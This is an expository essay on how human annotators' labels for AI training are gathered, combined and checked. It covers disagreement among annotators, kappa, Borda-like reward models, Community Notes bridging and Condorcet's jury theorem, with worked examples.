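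Some labels can be checked against an external standard, and the crowdworkers' labels didn't always meet it. They often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking them. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect much fact-checking, and thought that other methods might teach honesty better than human feedback alone. Because the crowdworkers were free to define "helpful" themselves, there was little assurance that the replies they found helpful were also accurate.

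### When the roles get tangled

Coyne describes three failures that follow from confusion about the annotators' role. In *self-defeat*, parts of a project work against each other, as when a developer recruits a wide range of people to catch different kinds of harm and then averages their differences away. He thinks InstructGPT had a mild case, because OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups they could judge for, and so sought knowledge its researchers lacked. This seems right. He also cites the test on sensitive text, which is less convincing, since OpenAI scored that test by agreement with its own labels. His example from Anthropic is doubtful too. He says the company diluted its crowdworkers' judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, a messaging service, but Bai and colleagues introduce the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

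*Fragmentation* happens when vague instructions lead annotators to answer different questions. Coyne's example is OpenAI asking contractors to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply company policy, their own sense of these words or the community's. But the sentence comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, which also define all three terms, with examples and rules for trade-offs. All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions were clear, although Coyne could reply that people don't always notice when they have understood a question differently from each other.

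In OpenAI's instructions for rating toxicity, the middle score covers text that is "slightly toxic, or could be considered toxic by some people". One contractor might give that score because the text bothers her a little. Another might not be bothered but give the same score because he thinks his sister would object, and the dataset would not show the difference.

Fragmentation may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, as Coyne suggests, but there must be other causes too. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though they presumably knew what they were looking for.

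*Misattribution* is a mismatch between how a company describes its annotation and how the process works. A company might announce that people from around the world decided what its chatbot may say, when it had hired those people for agreeing with its staff and overruled them when they didn't. If the chatbot then does harm, the annotators appear partly to blame, even though the company made the decisions. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting the term "agency laundering" from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. Ouyang and colleagues can't fairly be accused of it, because they acknowledge their own influence and deny that they, their contractors or their customers are necessarily the right source of preferences. Phrases such as "aligned with human values" are more likely to misattribute decisions, because they don't identify which humans.

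Coyne proposes splitting annotation by question and choosing a role for each part. Designers could set the chatbot's tone themselves (extension), consult people with relevant knowledge about doses (evidence about facts), and poll a community about offensive lyrics (evidence about its views). For political controversies he favours authority, giving the example of whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He grants that the election has a factual answer, so a representative panel might have a legitimate say in whether the model gives that answer, but not in what the answer is.

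Splitting the work doesn't remove the designers' influence, because somebody has to assign the roles and decide how to weigh politeness against accuracy. Coyne admits that his question about who has the authority to decide arises again there. He also thinks open extension has the advantage of keeping responsibility for the model clearly with its developer.

### What happens to annotators who disagree?

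Evidence and authority both depend on annotators saying what they think. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and concluded that many annotators can't do so safely. On some platforms, workers whose labels depart from the instructions may lose payment and face platform-wide penalties. Workers therefore try to guess what the client wants, which the review calls "performative alignment".

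Paying annotators only for labels that match the majority can make the labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose ten annotators judge a joke, and six think it is harmless while four think it is harmful. Two of them picked at random would agree 47% of the time. If the client pays only for labels that match the majority, the four have a good reason to answer "harmless". If they all do, agreement rises to 100%, although nobody has changed their mind.

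The review also argues that Western norms become the default. Many annotation tools require a desktop computer, but about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. The review also reports that 42% of experiments drop minority groups from their data because the groups are too small to analyse. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper mostly by Google researchers, traces the problem to the instructions annotators receive. It argues that most annotators live in the Global South, often work for very low pay, and have to sort people into social categories chosen by clients in rich Western countries. On this account, hiring annotators in more countries changes little as long as the same clients choose the categories.

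It is harder to say how common the penalties are, because Munir and colleagues grouped papers by theme and didn't survey workers. Their first filter automatically kept any paper whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned terms such as "invisible work" or "epistemic justice", so critical papers passed it easily. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, supplied more than half of the 30,897 initial records, but a stricter filter left only 18 of its papers in the final set.

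Smart and colleagues write that annotators seldom get a channel to question their instructions, but the InstructGPT contractors had a chat room with the researchers, and 17 of the 19 who answered a survey said their pay was fair. The team was small and selected, the survey came from the people they worked for, and half of them didn't respond, so their experience may tell us little about the industry. Still, it suggests that clients who punish dissent could choose not to.

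### Do different people give different labels?

In their review, Munir and colleagues describe a study by Desmond Patton and others in which students and community members labelled Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago for aggression. The community members flagged more posts. According to the review, the students "consistently underestimated" aggression, and the community members flagged more because they wanted to protect their neighbourhoods.

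The community members may have recognised threats that the students missed, because they knew the slang and the people involved. Or both groups may have seen the same signs, and the community members may have flagged doubtful posts because a missed threat could get somebody killed. In that case, they had a lower threshold for raising the alarm, which may be sensible, rather than better knowledge of the posts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need evidence beyond the labels, such as what the writers meant or what happened afterwards.

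In another experiment reported in the review, Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how individual annotators would label comments, and let users choose the make-up of an imaginary jury. Changing the jury altered 14% of the verdicts on toxicity. The review concludes from this that truth is "functionally a product of who is invited to the table", although 86% of the verdicts stayed the same. At a company that filters millions of comments, a 14% change would still affect a great many decisions.

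Fleisig's dissertation, *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (2026), describes a system she first published with two colleagues in 2023. It predicts which group a possibly offensive text targets, and then how members of that group would rate it. It was 22% better at predicting individual ratings than a baseline that ignored differences between annotators, and 33% better at predicting how much annotators would disagree. These results don't measure how often the targeted group and the majority disagree. But the differences between annotators can't be due only to carelessness, because information about who they were helped predict their ratings.

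Fleisig found that questions about people's online experiences and preferences could replace much of the demographic data, such as race and sexuality. This is a reason not to treat any member of a group as its spokesperson. Two women of the same age may disagree about a comment because one of them moderates a forum and the other has never used one.

### What if the question is about a plain fact?

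An annotator's background may not matter for plain facts. The safe dose of a medicine doesn't depend on who checks it, so pharmacists in Dhaka and Ohio should give it the same label. Fleisig accepts that majority labels work well when the truth is clear, because the few who disagree were probably not paying attention. For such questions, a developer should choose annotators for what they know. A demographic quota would make the labels worse if it brought in people who knew less.

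The reply comes from standpoint epistemology, the view that people's position in society affects what they can know. Coyne uses it to argue that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm somebody. In one of the papers that Munir and colleagues reviewed, academic and clinical experts judged whether simplified texts would be easy enough for readers such as people with intellectual disabilities, and they frequently overestimated how much these readers would understand. Whether someone has understood a text is a matter of fact, which you can check by asking them questions about it. The readers were in a better position than the experts to know whether the texts were easy enough.

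This changes who counts as an expert on the question, but the fact is still the same for every group. Experience also has limits. A patient may be the first to know that a drug makes her dizzy, but she can't tell from that what dose is safe.

It is uncertain how much more accurate people with direct experience are. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that people with such experience were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowdworkers on specialised tasks. Elsewhere in their review, they use the same figure to compare volunteers with paid workers, and explain that the volunteers cared more about the work. The volunteers may also have had direct experience, in which case the figure can't show whether experience or motivation made them more accurate.

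For facts of this kind, Coyne recommends a diverse pool of annotators over one that matches the population, because the aim is to include people who would notice each harm. But a diverse pool helps only if those people see the items that contain the harm. Suppose 5% of annotators belong to the group that a comment targets, and the developer sends each comment to three annotators at random. About 14% of the comments will reach at least one member of the group, and fewer than 1% will reach at least two, the number needed for a majority.

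## How is one verdict made from reviewers who disagree?

If two of three annotators call a comment harmless and the third calls it harmful, the developer usually still wants one label for it. A *consensus label* is the single label a developer gets by combining several reviewers' verdicts, even if the reviewers disagreed. The same verdicts can produce one label, the opposite label or no label, depending on the rule for combining them.

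### Is a painted duck a bird?

Suppose a company is training a program to recognise what is in photographs, and one photograph shows a plate with a duck painted on it. Annotators must label it "bird" or "not bird". Their instructions say to choose "bird" if the image contains a bird, which doesn't settle whether a painted duck counts. Nineteen annotators label the photograph without seeing each other's answers. Ten choose "bird" and nine choose "not bird".

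The plate is labeled "bird" under a majority vote. If the company requires a two-thirds majority, the plate gets no label, or the label "ambiguous". Under *adjudication*, a senior annotator or an expert decides the disputed items, so one person's opinion replaces those of nineteen people.

The company may also mix in test questions with preset answers (the gold labels described earlier) and drop annotators who fail them. Suppose one test question is a photograph of a toy parrot, the preset answer is "not bird", and three of the ten who called the duck a bird also call the parrot a bird. Without those three, "not bird" wins nine to seven, so the company's answer about the parrot has decided the label for the plate, which the company never looked at.

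If the final dataset contains only the winning label, nobody who uses it can tell a 10–9 "bird" from a 19–0 "bird".

Real projects have many such items. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes how Google collected judgements on 10,668 pairs of an image and a label. Each pair got 19 ratings from people in the United States, India and Canada, who could choose "Bird", "Not Bird" or "Unable to tell". A second group then gave 14 more ratings to each of the 8,326 pairs on which the first group had disagreed or its majority had differed from a vision model's answer. After both rounds, 4,300 pairs were a clear yes, 2,264 were a clear no, and 4,104 were still ambiguous. More than half of the pairs for "bird" were ambiguous. The images were unusually hard because the people who submitted them were looking for ones that a machine would get wrong.

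More votes won't settle whether a duck painted on a plate counts as a bird, because the company hasn't decided what it wants. An app that counts wildlife shouldn't include the painted duck, but someone searching for bird pictures might want it.

### Agreement by chance

Developers often check how often annotators agree before relying on their labels. The percentage of labels they agree on can be very misleading when one label is rare.

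Two reviewers can agree on 90% of answers without agreeing on a single error. Suppose they each check the same 100 answers and flag five as errors, with no overlap. They agree only on the 90 answers that neither of them flagged.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement you would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

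If each reviewer flagged 5% of the answers at random, both would flag an answer 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and neither would flag it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two reviewers agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. If four of each reviewer's five flags had been on the same answers, their agreement would have risen only from 90% to 98%, but kappa would have risen to 0.79.

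Agreement on preference labels tends to be low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Kappa doesn't measure accuracy. Two reviewers who flag the same five correct answers, and miss every real error, get a kappa of 1.

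### When the majority contradicts itself

A chatbot tells a traveller that the bus to the airport takes about 40 minutes, but it takes 46. The company's rule is that an answer contains an error if it is false and the falsehood matters. One reviewer thinks the answer is false and could make somebody miss a flight. Another thinks it is false but that six minutes won't matter. The third thinks "about 40" covers 46, so the answer isn't false, but that it would matter if it were.

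| Reviewer | Is it false? | Would that matter? | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer applied the rule correctly, but their majority votes don't follow it. They voted two to one that the answer is false, two to one that the falsehood matters, and two to one that there is no error.

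The label now depends on which questions the form includes. If it includes the first two and software works out the third, the answer goes into the dataset as an error, but if it includes only the third, the answer goes in as correct.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it has to accept any consistent set of opinions, count everybody equally and treat every question the same way. Voting on the first two questions and deriving the third avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't treat every question the same way.

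For a developer, separate answers seem worth that drawback. They show whether the chatbot needs better timetables or the reviewers need a clearer idea of what matters. They also let the developer answer the first question by timing the bus instead of asking reviewers.

### What does a reward model count?

Training a reward model also combines votes, though nobody explicitly counts them. It uses the formula from earlier, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that an annotator prefers one of them. This formula is called the *Bradley–Terry model*, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer one score for all reviewers, so if 60 reviewers love an answer and 40 hate it, the score can't describe both groups.

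*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, the learned scores rank the answers in the same order as the *Borda count*. This voting rule gives candidates points based on their place on each ballot. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

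Fitting the model adjusts each answer's score until the formula predicts as many wins as that answer actually had (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores). A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most wins get the highest scores. The Borda count also ranks candidates by total wins, because a candidate's points on a ballot are the number of rivals ranked below it.

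Suppose 60 reviewers rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 40, so it wins every head-to-head vote. But the Borda count gives

- A: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120 points
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points
- C: 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40 points

The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 ahead of A, so training would push the chatbot towards B. By the formula, 42% of reviewers would prefer A to B, but 60% actually do.

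B leads only because C was included. All 100 reviewers prefer B to C, which gives B many easy wins. If the developer had left C out, A would have beaten B 60 to 40. The choice of which bad answers to include can therefore change which good answer wins.

B looks like a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. But developers may get this compromise without having chosen it. Reviewers can also benefit from lying under this rule. If the 60 who like A pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then B falls to 80 points and A wins with 120. Paid annotators rarely know enough about each other's answers to try this, but an organised group of users might.

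The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off students on applying to college. Most of these students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps American students from poorer families, so training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant makes 80 students lose one point of benefit each and 20 gain 50 points each. Mentioning it would produce a net gain of 920 points but lose the vote 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a click on "A is better" doesn't show how much better.

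Real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because data are limited and a reward model has to estimate scores for answers that nobody compared. OpenAI's contractors came close to meeting one condition for each prompt, since a full ranking compares every pair of answers. The theorem is best read as a description of the method's goal when people disagree.

### Approval from both sides

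On political questions, a simple vote favours whichever side has more voters. X, formerly Twitter, uses a different rule for Community Notes, a feature in which users write notes to correct misleading posts and other users rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain the rule in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name.

The first version required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes the old rule as a simple majority and says it was replaced on 28 February 2022. Since then the platform has used a *bridging* algorithm, which publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

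The algorithm has to work out who usually disagrees. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out, it doesn't start from categories such as "liberal" and "conservative", but infers people's viewpoints from how they vote. It predicts every rating, with "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, using

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(rater) is how generous the rater is, and i(note) is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The two f values are the positions of the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

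In the 2022 version, the platform published a note if i(note) was at least 0.40. The fitting penalises large i values five times as heavily as large f values, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to the note's helpfulness.

For example, two notes could each have 100 ratings, 96 of them "helpful", and both would have passed the 84% rule. On the first note, the 96 raters who found it helpful are all on the left, and the four who didn't are all on the right. The second note has 50 raters from each side, and 48 on each side found it helpful. In this example, μ is 0.5, the raters are equally generous, and their positions are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Placing the first note at −0.5 explains all its ratings, so its i(note) is about 0 and it stays hidden. Viewpoint can't explain the second note's ratings, since both sides gave the same ones, so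 its i(note) is about 0.46 and the platform publishes it.

A simpler kind of bridging appears in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), an account of a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. The first note would get 0% and the second 96%.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users outside the programme. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The figure for the old rule was 22%. But the researchers used this survey to choose their algorithm, so the 41% probably overstates its effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the figure was 26%, with no comparison to the old rule. The surveys also measured whether notes changed people's minds, which a persuasive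 false note could do too.

The algorithm itself removes some disagreement by excluding raters. The 2022 version first gave the notes provisional labels, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, and ran again. Together with a similar filter on people who had written unpopular notes, this removed about half the raters. Wojcik and colleagues wanted to keep out very low-quality raters, but a careful rater with unusual views could also be excluded.

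Somebody also has to decide how many kinds of disagreement count. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that one line of disagreement isn't enough. The first line divides left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream news. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, as they acknowledge. But two raters with the same politics and opposite views of health agencies can agree on a note about vaccines, and the current formula doesn't count that as agreement across a divide.

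In July 2025, X began a pilot in which AI programs also write notes. People still rate the notes, and an AI-written note needs the same approval from both sides.

### The case for keeping disagreement

All these rules end in a single verdict, and some researchers think developers should keep more of what the reviewers said.

The simplest way is to store a *label distribution*. If six of ten annotators call a joke harmless and four call it harmful, the dataset records 60% harmless and 40% harmful. When a model is trained on those numbers, the usual penalty is lowest if it gives "harmful" a probability of 40%. With a majority-vote label, the penalty is lowest at a probability of zero.

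*Jury learning*, the method Gordon and colleagues used to change the make-up of an imaginary jury, keeps track of individual annotators. A developer says who should be on the jury, for example six women and six men, and the system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their labels and combines them into one verdict. The developer has to choose whose judgments the verdict represents, and can see how a different jury would have voted.

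Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply. They tried it on Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. On *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The researchers then scored each reply by the bottom end of its spread, which is low if any sizeable group of labels is against it. With this scoring, the better of their two versions ranked the harmful reply higher 13% of the time. It was slightly worse at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts (66% against 68%). This is a cautious way to use disagreement, and it would be unsuitable for some uses, such as a chatbot for writing poetry.

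Keeping disagreement makes more sense if it isn't just carelessness. Zhang and colleagues looked at the two preference datasets mentioned above and found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then sorted samples of the disagreements by hand into ten causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and annotators differed over which they preferred. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, because some annotators missed a mistake or didn't mind it.

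These disagreements had little effect on reward models' scores. One model, trained on combined scores from 1 to 5, scored one answer 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points above when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained this way gets about the same reward for satisfying one group as for satisfying everyone.

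Identifying the causes of disagreement is also partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified the same disagreements by cause, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement is also useful on questions with a right answer. People with different backgrounds tend to make different mistakes, and a majority vote can overrule the few who know the subject best. People who disagree also have to give reasons, which brings out evidence nobody would otherwise have mentioned. If the record shows that annotators split over a certain kind of post, that is a reason to be less confident in any system trained on their labels.

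The warning seems to me the most useful of these for annotation, and it requires only that the developer keep the votes. Annotators who label items alone miss the benefit of exchanging reasons because they never discuss the items. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend collecting people's justifications along with their judgements, which would help, since a 60–40 split doesn't show why people voted as they did.

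González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a related case for pluralism, the view that several perspectives give better knowledge than one. Blind spots often show up only when you compare points of view. Their example is primatology, where researchers explained social hierarchies mainly by what males did until more women entered the field and noticed the active part that females played. This is a good argument for including more people but a weaker one for keeping every label, because primatologists changed their account rather than recording both accounts in proportion to their support.

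### An error by whose standard?

Whether a label is a mistake can depend on whether you compare it with the group's view or the annotator's own. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of two annotators judging whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes, the other says no, and each gives the same answer when asked again.

Suppose one annotator labels an item offensive and stands by that label, but two others say the item isn't offensive. The label is an error if errors are judged against the group's consensus, but correct if a label counts as an error only when the annotator who gave it later rejects it.

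Chew and colleagues applied both standards to a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The researchers took the label with the most approvals as the group's answer. They counted a label as an individual error if the annotator who chose it said during the review that the explanation for it didn't make sense.

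The standards gave opposite results for ambiguous items, those for which annotators had approved more than one label. Under the group's standard, ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by about nine, raising a typical annotator's error rate from roughly 6% to 35%. Under the individual standard, it multiplied the odds by 0.68, lowering the rate from about 8% to 6%. Annotators seem to have been at least as comfortable with their own labels on ambiguous items as on other items.

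The first result is less surprising than it looks, because if annotators approve two different labels for an item and only one can be the group's answer, some of the labels are likely to count as errors by definition. Chew and colleagues accept that their measure of ambiguity shows where annotators disagree but not why. The study also had only four annotators, so it provides little evidence about people in general.

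Neither standard is external. The group standard is agreement with other people, and the individual standard is agreement with yourself two months later, which is similar to the situation of Wittgenstein's diarist. Another of the paper's examples is the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One annotator labels it true and the other labels it false, both times. If the second annotator never changes their mind, their label will never count as a mistake under the individual standard, even though the claim is true.

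### Somebody still has to choose

That example is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to keep all disagreement. Many items have one right answer, and for those a label distribution mixes knowledge with error. If 30% of annotators think the vitamin D claim is false, a model trained on the distribution learns to give a true claim a 30% chance of being false. That is a good estimate of what annotators believe and a bad estimate of the risk to bones. On such items a developer should look the answer up. (Whether a majority of ordinary reviewers would get it right is the question that Condorcet's jury theorem addresses.)

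A system often has to take one action even when there is no single right answer. Suppose a forum's label for the joke records that 40% of annotators called it harmful. The forum must still leave the joke up or take it down. The joke stays up if the threshold for removal is 50%, and comes down if it is 30%. The label keeps a record of the minority's votes, but whoever sets the threshold decides how much they count.

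Jury learning has the same gap. A developer who wants a jury that represents the users has to decide whether that means all users, the users who read a joke, or the users the joke is about. A jury of people who enjoy insult comedy will pass jokes that a jury of the jokes' targets would remove. The method makes this choice visible, which is an advantage over a majority vote of whoever was working that day, but it doesn't determine who should make the choice.

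A chatbot can also tell the user that people disagree. That is probably the best answer for the necklace, but it would make the vitamin D question sound open when it is settled. Somebody therefore has to decide first which kind of question it is.

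## When does agreement among reviewers track the truth?

If 30% of annotators think a true claim about vitamin D is false, a majority vote will usually still label it true. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority gets such a question right. His jury theorem is the best argument for trusting a panel of ordinary reviewers over a single good one, but it rests on assumptions that annotation projects often violate.

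The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every reviewer has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, that p is above one half, and that the reviewers are right or wrong independently of each other. Independence means that learning that one reviewer got an item wrong doesn't change the chance that the next one did. For an odd number of reviewers n,

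P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of reviewers who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k reviewers out of n. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right 31% of the time, four 36% and all five 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With eleven reviewers it is right 92% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

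By the same formula, when p is below one half, adding reviewers makes the majority less likely to be right. If reviewers are each right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%.

Adding two reviewers to a panel changes the majority verdict only if it was decided by one vote and both new reviewers vote against it. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the added pairs correct seven wrong verdicts for every three right ones they overturn. If each is right 40% of the time, they correct two wrong verdicts for every three right ones they overturn.

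The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. It therefore doesn't apply when the reviewers' votes define the correct answer, though that answer can still be a social fact, such as what Glaswegians find rude.

### A mistake that everyone shares

Reviewers who never meet can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or methods, or even work in the same hot room. Annotators, for example, usually have the same instructions.

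Suppose a company asks reviewers to use a dosage chart to mark answers about medicines as correct or incorrect, and the chart is wrong for 20% of the items. Every reviewer who follows the chart gets those items wrong. Each reviewer is right 87.5% of the time on the remaining items, and therefore 70% of the time overall, as before.

| Reviewers | 70% each, independent | 40% each, independent | 70% each, with the faulty chart |
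|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

Adding reviewers can't raise accuracy in the last column above 80%. Dietrich and List (2004) proved a general version of this in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury grows, its chance of reaching a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence isn't misleading. The extra reviewers raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, but they can't correct for a misleading chart.

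The faulty chart raises the agreement rate, so the company can't count on a low rate to reveal the problem. Two independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items, while two reviewers with the faulty chart agree on about 83%, because they always agree when the chart is wrong. If the company corrected the chart and its reviewers were then right 87.5% of the time on all items, agreement would fall to 78%, and a manager who watched only the agreement rate would think the correction had made things worse.

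The votes don't give the manager the information they need, because reviewers agree both when the chart misleads them all and when an item is very easy. With eleven reviewers and the faulty chart, about 52% of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Sending disputed items to a senior annotator wouldn't help, because all the disputes would be about items where the chart is right. The company would do better to check ten of the unanimous verdicts against another source. With the faulty chart, the chance that all ten would be correct is less than one in a thousand.

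Shared influences don't always put a ceiling on accuracy. If a confusing layout lowers everyone's accuracy from 90% to 60% on some items, a large enough panel will still get them right. As *Odds Law* (2026) explains, the ceiling comes from items on which the shared influence pushes reviewers below one half. Otherwise correlation only reduces the value of extra votes. If γ is the correlation between any two reviewers' results, the votes of n reviewers are about as informative as those of

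n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand reviewers are worth about ten.

Correlation also makes unanimous mistakes much more common. If fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will all be wrong on about one item in 20 million. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation in which strongly correlated advisers of the same accuracy were all wrong on about 1.5% of items.

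### Are reviewers right more than half the time?

A reviewer who is right about most answers can still be wrong about most answers of a certain kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a court case in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. A juror who is right in most cases will probably be wrong in most cases like this one, and so will the other jurors.

Reviewers also differ in ability. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time should work alone rather than vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. In a very large panel, independent reviewers only need to be better than chance on average for the majority to be reliable.

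Reviewers may be less accurate at checking facts than at noticing bad grammar or a refusal to answer, because checking facts takes more effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. The models' error rates are long out of date, but the experiment was mainly about the crowdworkers.

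Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the user's request lowered it much less. A high score was therefore weak evidence that a text was accurate.

The other group had trouble judging facts even when the form asked about them directly. In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues included a reply to a completely different prompt. Annotators rated it below the other reply more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as having more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their low opinion of the reply seems to have led them to find more errors in it.

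The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. To estimate the true error rates, they labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for the assertive replies. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious replies than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims.

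The researchers labeled the replies while testing their own hypothesis, and they admit that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. An outside fact-checker who didn't know which replies were meant to sound confident would have been better. Still, their result fits the overall scores, which rose with how assertive a text sounded (a correlation of 0.68).

A confident tone is a shared cause of error, because every reviewer of an answer reads the same words. If only 40% of reviewers notice a mistake in a confident answer, a majority of five will catch it 32% of the time. (Whether models learn to sound confident from this kind of approval is a separate question.)

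### Do reviewers know what they chose?

A label is supposed to record a judgement the reviewer made and could stand by. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method from psychology. In a 2005 experiment, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

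Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and showed each person 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, Wu asked the participant to justify the choice on a new page that showed the chosen reply. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

One participant chose a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the reply the participant had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that reply for "specific and accurate information".

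Participants reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the reply that had been swapped in. Another 34.5% described the reply that the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that these participants remembered something about it. A further 35.5% were too vague to match with either reply (such as "Good response. I like it"), and the remaining 9% reported the swap.

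The experiment is weaker evidence about labels than the 91% suggests. The participants had already clicked on their preferred reply before the swap, and in a real project that click would be the label. Someone who can't recall which of two similar replies they just chose may still choose the same one if asked again. Showing people the same pairs twice would test this directly, and Wu lists it as future work. Some participants may also have noticed the swap but decided that a website glitch wasn't worth reporting. Nine people never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

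This is also a small, single-author study. The 200 swaps came from 50 people, so they aren't 200 independent results, and Wu's margin of error (86% to 94%) is probably a little too narrow. AI models did the initial coding of the justifications. The study still casts doubt on whether asking annotators to explain their labels is a good check, since 21% of the explanations defended a choice the person hadn't made.

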